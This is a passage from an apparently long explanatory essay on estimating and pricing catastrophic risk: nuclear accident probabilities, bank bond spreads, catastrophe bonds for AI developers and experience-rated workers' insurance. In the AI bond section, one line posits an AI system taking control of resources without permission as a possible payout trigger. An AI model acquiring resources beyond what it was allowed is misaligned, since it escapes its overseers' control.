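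A shared cause can also be something ordinary, such as the same mechanic servicing both generators badly. The second generator might then have a 1-in-5 chance of failing if the first fails, and that alone would raise the calculated probability tenfold.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan was a failure of this kind. Raju (2014) points out in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that the site had 13 backup generators and the tsunami disabled all but one. If each had an independent 1-in-10 chance of failing in a year, the odds of losing 12 together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

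TEPCO, the plant's owner, had estimated the core damage frequency at about 1 in a million, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014). Its analysts had considered only accidents that began inside the plant, which left out earthquakes and tsunamis. They had also studied each reactor separately and assumed that one without power could draw it from a neighboring reactor. In the accident, the neighboring reactors had no power to supply, and three reactors melted down.

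Analysts know about shared causes, and modern American assessments include many of them. But Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the calculation can't properly allow for links between the event that starts an accident and the equipment meant to stop it, so the answer tends to come out too low. Missing paths push it in the same direction, since each would have added something to the total. According to Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, plants' own assessments had failed to capture 30% of the notable near misses at American reactors between 2000 and 2010. (Cautious assumptions about the paths that analysts do include can push the answer up, though the NRC tells them to be realistic.)

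### Fifty years of estimates

Raju cites an early example from 1966, when General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million. The company reasoned that three major systems would each fail only once in a hundred years, then multiplied the three probabilities.

The first full assessment was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team's best estimate of the probability of core damage was 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The team also found that small pipe breaks and human errors could matter more than the large pipe break that designers had prepared for.

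The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) describes what happened next. In 1978 a review committee praised the study for making the subject more rational but thought its error margins were far too narrow, partly because the team had poor data and couldn't quantify failures with shared causes. The NRC told its staff not to rely on the results uncritically. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 followed the kind of path that Rasmussen's team had identified as a major danger, and investigators concluded that the NRC should use risk assessment more. In 1988 the NRC asked operators to look for weak points at every plant, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using risk assessment widely, alongside its older safety rules.

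Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors, which ranged from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 5 in 100,000. The median matches the 1975 figure largely by coincidence, because Rasmussen's team did not quantify the risk from earthquakes or from fires and floods inside the plant.

### Eight accidents or three

Raju compared such estimates with the accident record. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years and suffered eight core-damage accidents: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. That is about one accident for every 1,900 reactor-years, or 5 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

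Raju challenged claims by companies selling new reactors to India that the reactors' core damage frequencies were below 1 in a million. For one of these designs, the French EPR, Raju estimated a probability of about 1 in 100 billion that the true rate was as low as claimed. That calculation treats Fukushima as a single accident and allows for large improvements in safety over time.

The number is weaker evidence against the maker's claim than it looks, because it depends on Raju's assumption that safety had improved at most fiftyfold since the early reactors. To meet the claim, the EPR would have to be about 700 times safer than the historical average. Past accidents can't show whether it is that safe, because none of them happened to an EPR, but they do show that a buyer needs a very good reason to believe the claim.

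A fairer test uses the median American estimate of 5 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, which engineers calculated for reactors that already exist. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.76. Whether the record contradicts this depends on what counts as an accident. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues accept only five of Raju's eight accidents, because the French and East German ones damaged less than 1% of the core. The three Fukushima accidents also shared one cause, so a test that assumes independent accidents should count them once.

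| What counts | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 5 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Raju's list | 8 | 5.2 in 10,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 3.9 in 10,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Full core damage only | 5 | 3.3 in 10,000 | 1 in 870 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 2.0 in 10,000 | 1 in 24 |

The last row seems the most defensible for this purpose. A 1-in-24 coincidence is enough to suspect, but not prove, that the world's reactors have been more dangerous on average than American engineers think American ones are. Even if so, the engineers could be right about American reactors, since the United States has none like Chernobyl's.

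In the NRC staff's reply, Siu and colleagues mainly object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats every reactor as identical and assumes that nobody has learned anything since the 1960s. A regulator has to decide about one plant, with its own equipment and site. Siu and colleagues also note that such calculations had produced estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000, depending on which reactors and accidents each one included.

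The American record contains one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years, which alone is too little data to estimate the accident rate precisely. Siu and colleagues calculate that this record is compatible with any rate from roughly 1 to 80 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, a range that includes both the engineers' median and Raju's figure.

This is a good defense against replacing engineering estimates with a world average, but it doesn't show that the engineers' numbers are right, and Siu and colleagues don't claim it does. They accept that the uncertainties span orders of magnitude. They also accept that published error ranges, already about tenfold or wider, usually leave out mistakes in the model itself and accidents nobody thought of. They think a large gap between the estimates and the record should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

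Because catastrophes are rare, researchers also study smaller accidents and extrapolate. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) collected 175 nuclear accidents and incidents and estimated the cost of each. Events costing more than $20 million had become rarer since the 1970s, especially after Chernobyl, and had settled at about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. From the distribution of costs, the paper estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. For about 400 reactors, that is a chance of 1 to 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

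*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* used more data than Raju had, but its estimate depends on rare disasters following the pattern of common mishaps. The estimate has also changed since a 2015 draft, which gave a 50% chance of an accident like Fukushima within 50 years. The paper couldn't measure how much the industry had improved since 2011.

### What a clean record proves

Plant owners often point to long periods without an accident. If the yearly chance of an accident is r, the chance of getting through n years without one is about

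e^(−rn)

If accidents occur independently at a constant yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(-rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3. So n accident-free years are reasonable evidence that the yearly rate is below about 3/n, but not that it is any lower.

If the $10 billion plant has run for thirty years without a disaster, that shows only that the annual probability of one is probably below 1 in 10. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the owner would need 3,000 years without a disaster, or thirty such years at each of 100 identical plants. Showing that a reactor design's disaster rate is below 1 in 100,000 a year would take 300,000 reactor-years without a disaster, or 750 years of operation for 400 reactors.

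Raju found that Indian officials called their safety record "impeccable" after 335 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that record only shows with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below about 1 in 110 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team had made a similar mistake when it called 200 reactor-years without a meltdown significant, since that is far too few to test the rate it was estimating, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

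The years since Fukushima are not much more informative. The industry has now passed 20,000 reactor-years, and the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists no major accident after 2011. Roughly 5,000 reactor-years have therefore passed without a major accident since the end of Raju's data, which puts the ceiling on the accident rate at 6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, slightly above the rate Raju calculated. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated that more than one core-melt accident could occur within a decade. None did, but if they had expected exactly one, the chance of none would still have been 37%.

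Other industries discover bad risk estimates sooner than the nuclear industry does. Raju mentions that Boeing expected the batteries on its 787 airliner to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the predicted rate, and the whole fleet stopped flying for inspection. An airline fleet builds up flight hours so quickly that a bad estimate can be exposed within a few years, but a reactor owner could pay a tax based on one for a lifetime.

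### What the odds do to the price

Suppose a nuclear accident would do $100 billion of damage. A tax equal to expected harm would be $1 million a year per reactor if the annual probability of an accident is 1 in 100,000, and $50 million if it is 5 in 10,000. A large reactor generates about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the first tax adds about 0.014 cents per kilowatt-hour and the second about 0.7 cents. The second tax is fifty times the first, which is a wider gap than the fourteenfold range of errors in the tax over which the chemical plant's owner still made the right choices.

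Part of the gap comes from charging for core damage when the charge should be for releasing radioactive material. Core damage means the fuel has overheated, but the material may not have escaped. A reactor usually sits inside a containment building designed to hold the material in, and at Three Mile Island it mostly worked. Chernobyl released about two million times as much radioactive iodine as Three Mile Island, according to figures from Siu and colleagues.

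A Level 1 risk assessment of a nuclear plant estimates the probability of core damage, Level 2 estimates the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 estimates the resulting deaths and economic losses. A tax on expected harm needs a Level 3 assessment, but few American plants have one, and the National Research Council described those as generally out of date.

Beyond core damage, the NRC's usual measure is the frequency of large early releases, which happen before people nearby can evacuate. Siu and colleagues count only Chernobyl, which gives a rate of about 7 in 100,000 per reactor-year. At Fukushima, evacuation began several hours before the first release, which greatly reduced people's radiation doses but didn't prevent the land from being contaminated. A tax on total damage therefore has to count Fukushima. Raju does, but also counts Three Mile Island as a large release, which makes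 the resulting rate too high.

| Source of the odds | Yearly odds per reactor | Tax for a $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The EPR's maker, large release | About 8 in 100 million | $8,000 |
| Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's model, Fukushima or worse | 1 to 3 in 100,000 | $1 million to $3 million |
| Median American estimate, core damage | 5 in 100,000 | $5 million |
| Chernobyl and Fukushima, as two accidents in 15,247 reactor-years | 1.3 in 10,000 | $13 million |
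| Raju's count, core damage | 5.2 in 10,000 | $52 million |

The first row is a seller's claim about a design with almost no history, and the last row uses the cost of Fukushima for every damaged core. Without those two rows, the range is $1 million to $13 million. That is narrow enough to be useful for a reactor with a comfortable profit, though an official who picked a figure in the middle could still be wrong by a factor of three or four.

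The $100 billion is also uncertain. In the cost data that Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette analyzed, a loss 100 times as large is only about 10 to 16 times as rare. Very large accidents therefore add more to expected harm than small ones do, and if the pattern held for losses of any size, expected harm would be infinite. An official would have to assume a maximum possible loss, and that assumption could affect the tax as much as the odds do.

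The same uncertainty affects the debate over whether the American limit on nuclear liability is a large subsidy. After a $100 billion accident, the industry would owe at most $16.3 billion, and others would bear the remaining $83.7 billion. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the limit is worth about $840,000 a year per reactor, or $80 million for 95 reactors. If the chance is 1.3 in 10,000, it is worth $11 million per reactor, or about $1 billion in total. Both estimates assume that the owners could have paid without the limit. If they would have gone bankrupt first, part of the subsidy comes from their limited assets and would exist without the law.

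Foreign suppliers have refused to accept even limited liability in India, and Raju thinks this shows that the industry privately distrusts its own estimates. At the official odds for one Indian plant, 1 in 10 million, insuring a reactor up to the legal limit should cost about $40 a year. The refusal is some evidence of distrust, but suppliers may also fear that a government would ignore the limit after a disaster and leave them with a bill no insurer could cover.

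### Who does the calculation

A tax based on these estimates would also depend on who made them. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?*, a conference paper by Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), compared 11 Japanese reactors with American ones of the same general type and generation. It included only accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running, so that Japan's earthquakes wouldn't distort the result. The estimated core damage frequencies for the Japanese reactors, from 0.75 to 4.3 in a million, were on average about a tenth of the American ones. Some were as low as those for new American designs.

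The authors don't believe that the Japanese reactors are ten times safer. They found some physical differences, such as emergency equipment added after Fukushima, but an earlier assessment had credited the main addition with only halving the risk. Japanese analysts also use lower failure rates for several important parts, in some cases by a factor of ten. For many of the reactors, the latest risk estimates are higher than those from 2004, despite the safety equipment added since then. The most likely explanation is that the earlier estimates were too low.

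This is a serious problem for a tax. On a $100 billion accident, an owner saves $1 million a year each time the estimated annual probability falls by 1 in 100,000, and lowering it by revising a spreadsheet costs less than installing a generator. Perrings had the same worry about firms that pay for the research used to set their bonds. At a minimum, the state would have to prescribe the failure rates and check the models. According to the National Research Council, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at that time reviewed an existing plant's assessment in detail only when the owner used it to request a change to the plant's license.

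Risk models are about to matter more in American reactor licensing. In March 2026 the NRC announced Part 53, a new set of licensing rules meant to make approval of advanced reactors faster and cheaper. It took effect on 29 April. Developers can still use the older rules, but those who choose Part 53 must build robust risk models, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Risk assessment is central to the new rules, whereas it mostly supplemented the old ones (Mondaq, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*). The models are hardest to check for new designs, because these have no operating record to compare them with.

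### Finding the weak point

Engineers can often tell which of two designs is safer, or which repair would help most, without knowing how dangerous either plant is. Licensing therefore doesn't have to depend on the absolute probability of an accident.

The reactor in the earlier example has two generators in the basement and faces a flood once in 1,000 years. Its core damage frequency is about 1 in 10,000. The owner could buy a third generator and put it beside the others, or move one of the existing generators uphill, where the flood can't reach it.

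| Change | Reduction in core damage, flood once in 1,000 years | Reduction, flood once in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Third generator in the basement | 2% | 16% |
| One of the two moved uphill | 96% | 82% |

Moving a generator is much better in both cases, even though the flood estimates differ by a factor of ten. The third generator is the better option only if the flood comes less than once in 50,000 years. Siu and colleagues note more generally that comparing two versions of a plant is less sensitive to many modeling errors, because the same errors affect both.

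The history supports this use of the method. Rasmussen's team was right to worry about small leaks and confused operators, even if it was wrong about how often reactors would suffer core damage. Later assessments identified the loss of all electrical power as a major danger decades before Fukushima. In Japan, Narukawa and colleagues traced the low estimates at four reactors partly to automatic switching of the emergency cooling water, which removes a step an operator might get wrong.

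The comparison is still wrong if nobody includes the flood in the model. The third generator then seems to cut the risk by 98%, and moving one uphill seems pointless. A tenfold error in the flood estimate wouldn't change the ranking, but it would change the size of a tax discount. For a $100 billion accident, moving the generator would earn the owner a discount of about $9.8 million a year if the flood comes once in 1,000 years, but $980,000 if it comes once in 10,000.

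## Can market prices measure the probability?

Unlike most engineers, investors lose money when their estimates are wrong, so economists have looked for a market price that depends on how likely a firm is to fail. For banks, the usual candidate is the price of subordinated debt, the bonds that Pennacchi wanted banks to sell. Holders of these bonds take losses before depositors do.

Someone who buys a ten-year subordinated bond can't withdraw the money early, whereas uninsured depositors can often withdraw theirs within months. Unlike a shareholder, the buyer earns only fixed interest even when the bank's risky bets succeed. So buyers should demand a bigger spread from a riskier bank, and a deposit insurer could base its premium on that spread.

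Extra risk can lower the spread on a bank's bonds once the bank is insolvent, which is when it is most dangerous. Suppose a bank owes $10 billion to depositors and $200 million to bondholders, but its assets are worth only $9.9 billion. If supervisors close it, the bondholders get nothing. If it first makes a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $300 million, they have an even chance of being repaid in full. They would want the bank to gamble, because the bet makes their bonds worth more, and a higher bond price means a lower spread.

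Many proposals would require large banks to keep bonds outstanding worth about 2% of their assets. The Federal Reserve Board and U.S. Treasury's *The Feasibility and Desirability of Mandatory Subordinated Debt* lists more than a dozen, starting in 1983. Under some, the price of the bonds would automatically trigger action. The economist Charles Calomiris proposed capping the spread at 50 basis points. His version for developing countries had a looser cap, and a bank that couldn't find buyers would have to shrink its assets by a twenty-fourth each month.

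### From a spread to a probability

If investors care only about average losses, the spread equals the yearly probability of failure multiplied by the share of their money they would lose. With a spread of 2% and an assumed loss of 80%,

probability of failure = 2% ÷ 0.8 = 2.5% a year, or 1 in 40.

But the spread pays investors for more than expected losses. A bank's bond is harder to sell quickly than a Treasury bond, its interest is taxed differently, and investors want the extra payment for recession risk that Pennacchi described. *Credit Spreads and Subordinated Debt* (Haubrich and Thomson, 2007) reports that default risk accounts for as little as 25% of the average spread. If that is true of this bond, only half a percentage point pays for expected losses, and the probability of failure is 1 in 160.

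The price does little by itself to discourage risk. The bank in the earlier example could make its guarantee worth $65.5 million more a year by switching to riskier assets. If it also had $300 million of subordinated debt and the spread on that debt rose by three percentage points, it would pay only $9 million more a year in interest. The spread would matter much more if the deposit insurer used it to set the premium on the other $10 billion.

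### What bank bonds have shown

Federal Reserve staff spent about a year interviewing people in the bond market, analyzing data and consulting supervisors for *Using Subordinated Debt as an Instrument of Market Discipline* (1999). They made no recommendation, but thought a well-designed requirement for banks to issue subordinated debt was feasible and would probably put significant extra pressure on the banks.

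Congress then asked the Federal Reserve and the Treasury whether to require banks to sell these bonds. Their joint report found that spreads had consistently reflected differences in risk between banks throughout the 1990s. The two agencies still advised against a requirement for the time being, because most of the largest banks already sold the bonds voluntarily and the benefit of forcing them to was uncertain.

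The earlier research that the Federal Reserve Board and U.S. Treasury reviewed had mixed results. Avery, Belton and Goldberg found almost no connection between spreads and the health of 71 banking companies in 1983 and 1984. Flannery and Sorescu studied 422 bonds from 1983 to 1991 and did find a connection, which was strongest in the last three years. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues found that government examiners often discovered problems several months before bond prices reflected them. Bliss and Flannery found that after a company's bonds changed in value, its managers were as likely to make the bonds riskier as safer.

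From 1998 Argentina required every bank to issue subordinated debt each year equal to 2% of its deposits, though the central bank later let banks hold more capital and cash instead. Calomiris and Powell found that safer banks were more likely to issue the debt, which suggests that lenders were charging risky banks more. But banks could borrow privately from other banks, the debt hardly traded, and the central bank didn't publish how each bank had complied. So although the policy may have discouraged risk, it gave outsiders no price to use. The evidence ends in 1999, before Argentina's 2001 financial crisis.

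Because bond sales are voluntary, a bank that would have to pay a very high spread may decide not to sell, and the data then leave out the prices that would have shown the most risk. Covitz, Hancock and Kwast (2004), in *A Reconsideration of the Risk Sensitivity of U.S. Banking Organization Subordinated Debt*, tried to correct for this using quarterly data on the 50 largest American banking companies. They estimated how likely each company was to sell bonds in a given quarter, partly from supervisors' confidential ratings, and then adjusted their analysis of spreads accordingly.

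The table shows how strong the evidence was that spreads varied with five measures of risk, such as the share of loans that had gone bad. A score above 11.1 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Period | Bonds sold | Score without the correction | Score with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | 31 | 10.4 | 27.4 |
| 1988–1992 | 120 | 90.8 | 80.4 |
| 1993–2002 | 232 | 15.8 | 40.2 |

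The result for the first period is fragile because the model used more than a dozen variables to explain 31 prices. The later results are solid evidence that investors charge riskier banks more. Requiring banks to sell bonds regularly would also produce the missing prices. *The potential role of subordinated debt programs in enhancing market discipline* adds that spreads reflect risk better around a new issue, when investors get fresh information and trading is easier.

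### Comparing banks is easier than tracking one

A regulator also needs to know whether the spread changes when a bank's risk does. *Getting the Most Out of a Mandatory Subordinated Debt Requirement* (Fan, Haubrich and colleagues, 2004) used a model of bond prices to test several proposals and found that spreads on ordinary subordinated bonds gave a fairly clean signal of bank risk. The exception was fixed-rate bonds that investors could sell back to the bank at a set price, because the value of that right obscured the signal.

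Peter Ritchken and James Thomson, two members of that team, studied actual spreads with C. N. V. Krishnan in *Monitoring and controlling bank risk*. After allowing for changes in the wider market, they found that changes in a bank's spread did not reflect changes in its risk. They also found that issuing subordinated debt did not change how much risk banks took.

These findings are compatible. Haubrich and Thomson explain that banks with larger spreads tend to be riskier, but a single bank's spread can also move because investors everywhere have become more nervous. A regulator could therefore use spreads to rank banks on a given day, but would have trouble telling whether one bank had become safer since last year, which is a serious drawback for a charge meant to reward care.

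The finding may be too pessimistic, because bank accounts record some problems long after they begin and investors may notice them first. Haubrich and Thomson report that when a bank's spread is much higher on long-term bonds than on short-term ones, its accounts tend to worsen soon afterward. A regulator could use that signal only if each bank had several bonds of different maturities outstanding.

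### When investors expect a rescue

Investors who think the government will rescue a bank have less reason to charge for its risk. Suppose they expect to lose 80% if the bank fails without a rescue, but think there is a 75% chance that the government will pay them in full. Their expected loss in a failure is then only 20%, so a spread of 2% would imply a 1-in-10 yearly chance of failure, rather than the 1 in 40 calculated earlier.

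American investors had good reason to expect rescues in the mid-1980s, when the government was protecting the creditors of large banks. In *Market Discipline in Banking Reconsidered*, Covitz, Hancock and Kwast (2004) found that after reforms made rescues less likely, bond spreads became more sensitive to risk and riskier banks began to sell fewer bonds than safer ones. This suggests that investors can price bank risk when they expect to bear it. But governments are most likely to rescue the banks whose failure would do the most damage, so bond prices are least reliable as a measure of risk for those banks.

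Markets gave little warning of the 2008 crisis. The cost of insuring large banks' debt against default fell for several years and was near its lowest in early 2007, months before the trouble began. Investors may have misjudged the risk or expected governments to protect them, as many governments later did, but it is impossible to tell which from the price alone.

In March 2023, by contrast, the Swiss regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's Additional Tier 1 bonds as UBS took over the bank. These bonds are riskier than ordinary subordinated debt and exist to absorb losses in a crisis. Shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received about 3 billion francs. The bonds had fallen sharply before the write-down, but customers had already withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in late 2022, so the bank's trouble was clear without bond prices. In October 2025 a Swiss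 court ruled the write-down unlawful, and the regulator appealed. The price of such a bond therefore depends partly on how investors expect officials and judges to divide the losses.

### Bonds that pay out after a named disaster

Ordinary bonds would be even less useful for the $10 billion chemical plant, because its owner can go bankrupt for many reasons other than an explosion. Suppose the yearly chance of an ordinary bankruptcy is 1%, the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1%, and bondholders lose everything in either case. The part of the spread that covers default is then 110 basis points. If the owner halves the risk of disaster by taking the $2 million precaution, that part of the spread falls to 105 basis points.

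A change of five basis points would be hard to detect because dealers' buying and selling prices for a bond can differ by that much. In the late 1990s, this gap was typically one to five basis points for large subordinated bond issues by the biggest American banks. After Russia defaulted in 1998, it widened to about ten for large issues and to 30 or more for small ones.

A catastrophe bond isolates the risk of a disaster from a firm's other risks. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The firm pays the investors a yearly fee for protection. If a defined event happens, such as an earthquake above a certain strength, the money goes toward the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

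Investors want to be paid more than their expected loss. According to Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), the yearly payment is usually the expected loss plus two to five times that amount, with higher multiples for poorly understood risks.

Suppose the plant's owner sells a $500 million catastrophe bond that loses everything if the plant explodes, and investors demand 0.5% a year to bear that risk. If that payment covers the expected loss plus an extra two to six times as much, the implied annual chance of an explosion is between 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 600. An official could multiply that chance by the full $10 billion in harm and set a risk tax of between $7 million and $17 million a year. The right tax is $10 million, and the owner in the earlier example makes the same choices at either end of that range.

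The price of a small bond could in principle provide the probability for a much larger charge. But investors, like insurers, would have no record of past disasters to learn from, so they would need the same sort of engineers as the tax official. With their own money at risk, they would have a reason to hire good engineers and to question an owner's optimistic assumptions.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

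Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and Weil, a law professor, propose catastrophe bonds for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They suppose that five companies each pay $10 million a year. They guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money each year and would want four to six times that on top, so the annual payment would be 10% to 14% of the money invested. The companies' combined $50 million a year would then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds a condition of a license.

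Under the proposal, each company would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on an independent index of its safety practices. This could reward careful companies, but the auditors who compiled the index would largely determine how much more a risky company paid than a safe one. Investors would decide whether the overall price was high enough. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. A lack of buyers might equally mean that investors couldn't estimate the risk or didn't trust the terms.

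It is hard to specify when the bond should pay. If it pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would allow faster payment, but it might happen without a catastrophe or fail to happen in one. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a threshold. This would avoid having to decide which company was responsible, but a careful company could end up paying for losses that a careless one caused.

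Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, in *AI Risk Bonds* (2026), propose similar bonds for failures of today's AI systems. Each developer would define the event that triggers its own bond, and auditors would rate the developer's safety practices for investors. Their mathematical model has an investor choosing between a safe asset that returns r for each dollar invested and an AI bond that returns R, or nothing if the event happens. If P is the probability that the investor assigns to the event, and a is how strongly the investor dislikes risk, the two are equally attractive when

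(1 − P)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

In the model, a developer can borrow more cheaply if it persuades investors that a disaster is less likely. But the same probability can produce very different prices. Suppose the safe asset returns 4% and investors put the chance of a disaster at 2%.

| Investor's attitude to risk | Return the AI bond must offer | Extra over the safe asset |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 6.1% | 2.1 percentage points |
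| Mild dislike (a = 1) | 7.8% | 3.8 percentage points |
| Strong dislike (a = 3) | 23.4% | 19.4 percentage points |

The model exaggerates the effect because the investor must put everything into one asset or the other. Still, an official who saw a return of 23.4% and assumed that investors were indifferent to risk would estimate the chance of disaster at about 16%, eight times the true figure.

Papyshev and colleagues conclude that markets can govern AI risks on their own. Their model doesn't support this, because P is only investors' estimate of the probability, and nothing in the model makes that estimate accurate. Papyshev and colleagues also expect investors to demand a higher return from a developer that defines its event too narrowly. But in their equation, a narrower definition makes P smaller, so investors would accept a lower return. A developer could get a cheap bond by choosing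 an event that almost never happens. The regulator would have to write one definition and apply it to every developer for the prices to be worth comparing.

### What an insurer's premium can reveal

Insurance premiums might also provide an estimate of the probability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers could make AI developers safer if the benefits of their inspections, conditions and pricing outweighed the moral hazard of being insured. But competing insurers may underprice the risk to win customers. Trout, who wrote the article and works for an AI insurance company, would prefer compulsory cover to be limited to catastrophes and provided by a single specialist insurer, ideally owned by the developers it insures.

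A single insurer could afford better research and could refuse to lower its standards, since developers couldn't switch to another insurer. But nobody could compare its premium with a rival's, and its owners would be the companies paying the premium. The premium would in effect be an expert committee's estimate. That might still be the best estimate available, especially if the insurer had to publish its method.

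Trout (2024) had earlier proposed getting the odds from forecasters. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, and independent experts would compete to forecast the cost of possible disasters. The competition should help keep developers honest about their own risks. But forecasters can build a track record only on fairly frequent events, such as small failures, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to catastrophes.

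### Losses beyond the investors' stake

Investors in a $500 million bond lose the same amount whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. If a developer makes its worst accidents ten times as destructive without making them more frequent, the price of the bond won't change. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that losses are capped by the investors' stake instead of the firm's assets.

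Regulators could get some of the missing information by requiring several bonds, with triggers at $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion of damage. Comparing their prices would show how likely investors think each size of disaster is. The bonds for the largest disasters would probably trade so rarely that their prices were mostly guesswork. Reti and Weil also point out that an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI companies' shares to fall, so investors would want extra payment for holding a bond that loses money at the same time.

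No set of bond prices can measure the probability of a disaster that destroys the financial system. Such a disaster would make both catastrophe bonds and government bonds worthless, so investors have no reason to charge extra for that risk on a catastrophe bond. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, and half of those disasters would end financial markets. Investors would charge only for the other half, so the price would imply a probability of 0.5%. If nine-tenths of the disasters would end markets, the price would imply 0.1%. A tax based on that price would fall as the share of market-ending disasters rose, even though the developer had become more dangerous.

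## Do advance charges make firms safer?

Even an accurate charge does little good if firms ignore it. Most proposals assume that a firm will take a precaution once the charge makes it worthwhile, but catastrophes are too rare to test this directly. If a tax halved the risk at all 100 plants in the earlier example, the expected number of disasters over ten years would fall from 1 to 0.5, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

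Researchers have instead studied charges for commoner dangers. The best evidence comes from insurance for injured workers, deposit insurance and bonds for oil wells.

### How past injuries become a premium

Most employers in North America insure their workers against injury, and many pay a premium that depends on their own past claims. This is called experience rating. Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006), in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, set out the formula that British Columbia's public insurer introduced in 1986. The insurer gives each industry a base rate, B, and charges most firms

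R = B × (1 + E)

where E is the percentage by which a firm's claim costs, per dollar of payroll, differ from its industry's average.

Suppose a bakery has a payroll of $1 million and the base rate is $3 per $100 of payroll, or $30,000 a year. It pays $36,000 if its claims cost 20% more than the industry average and $24,000 if they cost 20% less. The formula limits this adjustment to about a third in either direction, so the premium stays between $20,000 and $40,000. The bakery would therefore pay no more if its claims cost three times the average than if they cost a third more than average.

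American schemes can react more sharply to claims. *Experience Rating Workers’ Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012) gives the example of a small employer that has just become large enough for experience rating. A single claim of $3,700 could add $12,000 to its premiums over the next three years. This gives the employer equally strong incentives to prevent injuries and to keep them from being reported.

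### Do injuries fall?

Early studies lacked data on how strongly each firm's premium followed its claims. Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, used firm size as a stand-in, because larger American firms are usually more fully experience-rated. More generous benefits give workers more reason to claim but also make each claim more expensive for an experience-rated employer. Ruser therefore expected higher benefits to raise injury rates less in large firms than in small ones.

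Data from 25 manufacturing industries between 1972 and 1979 supported this for injuries in general, but less clearly for injuries that kept people off work. The weakness of this evidence is that large firms differ from small ones in other ways, such as being able to spread the cost of a safety officer over more workers.

Deaths are better evidence than injuries because an employer can hardly hide them. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi looked at deaths in a 1989 study, which Campolieti and colleagues list among those that generally support experience rating. But Moore and Viscusi studied the effect of workers' compensation benefits, so their result is only indirect evidence about how insurers should set premiums.

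British Columbia's new formula allowed a more direct test. Campolieti and colleagues followed 4,293 firms from 1983 to 1992, all of which had paid the same rate as the rest of their industry until the formula applied to them. The table shows how their claims changed, after adjusting for unemployment, wages and other influences.

| Type of claim | Yearly claims per 1,000 workers | Average cost | Change under experience rating |
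|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care only | 60.5 | $83 | 8.3% fall |
| Short-term disability | 64.4 | $1,807 | 8.5% fall |
| Long-term disability | 1.3 | $30,071 | 33.3% rise |
| Death | 0.05 | Not listed | No clear change |

There were few extra long-term claims, but at the average costs in the table, they added about $13,000 a year per 1,000 workers, more than the roughly $10,300 saved by the drop in minor claims.

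A flaw in the formula may be partly responsible. The insurer counted only costs that it paid within about two and a half years, and most of the cost of long-term disability comes later. An employer could keep the cost of a pension off its record by delaying the pension with appeals. Campolieti and colleagues suspect that firms hid minor injuries and fought the serious claims. Hiding injuries would explain why minor claims fell, but it is less clear why fighting serious claims would increase their number.

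The study also has no comparison group. All but 412 of the firms joined the scheme in 1987, so anything else that changed in the province that year could have affected the result. The size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers found an 8% drop in all claims using industry totals but a 21% drop using data on individual firms. They trust the 8% figure more, since the firm-level analysis required them to guess each firm's number of workers from the average wage in its industry.

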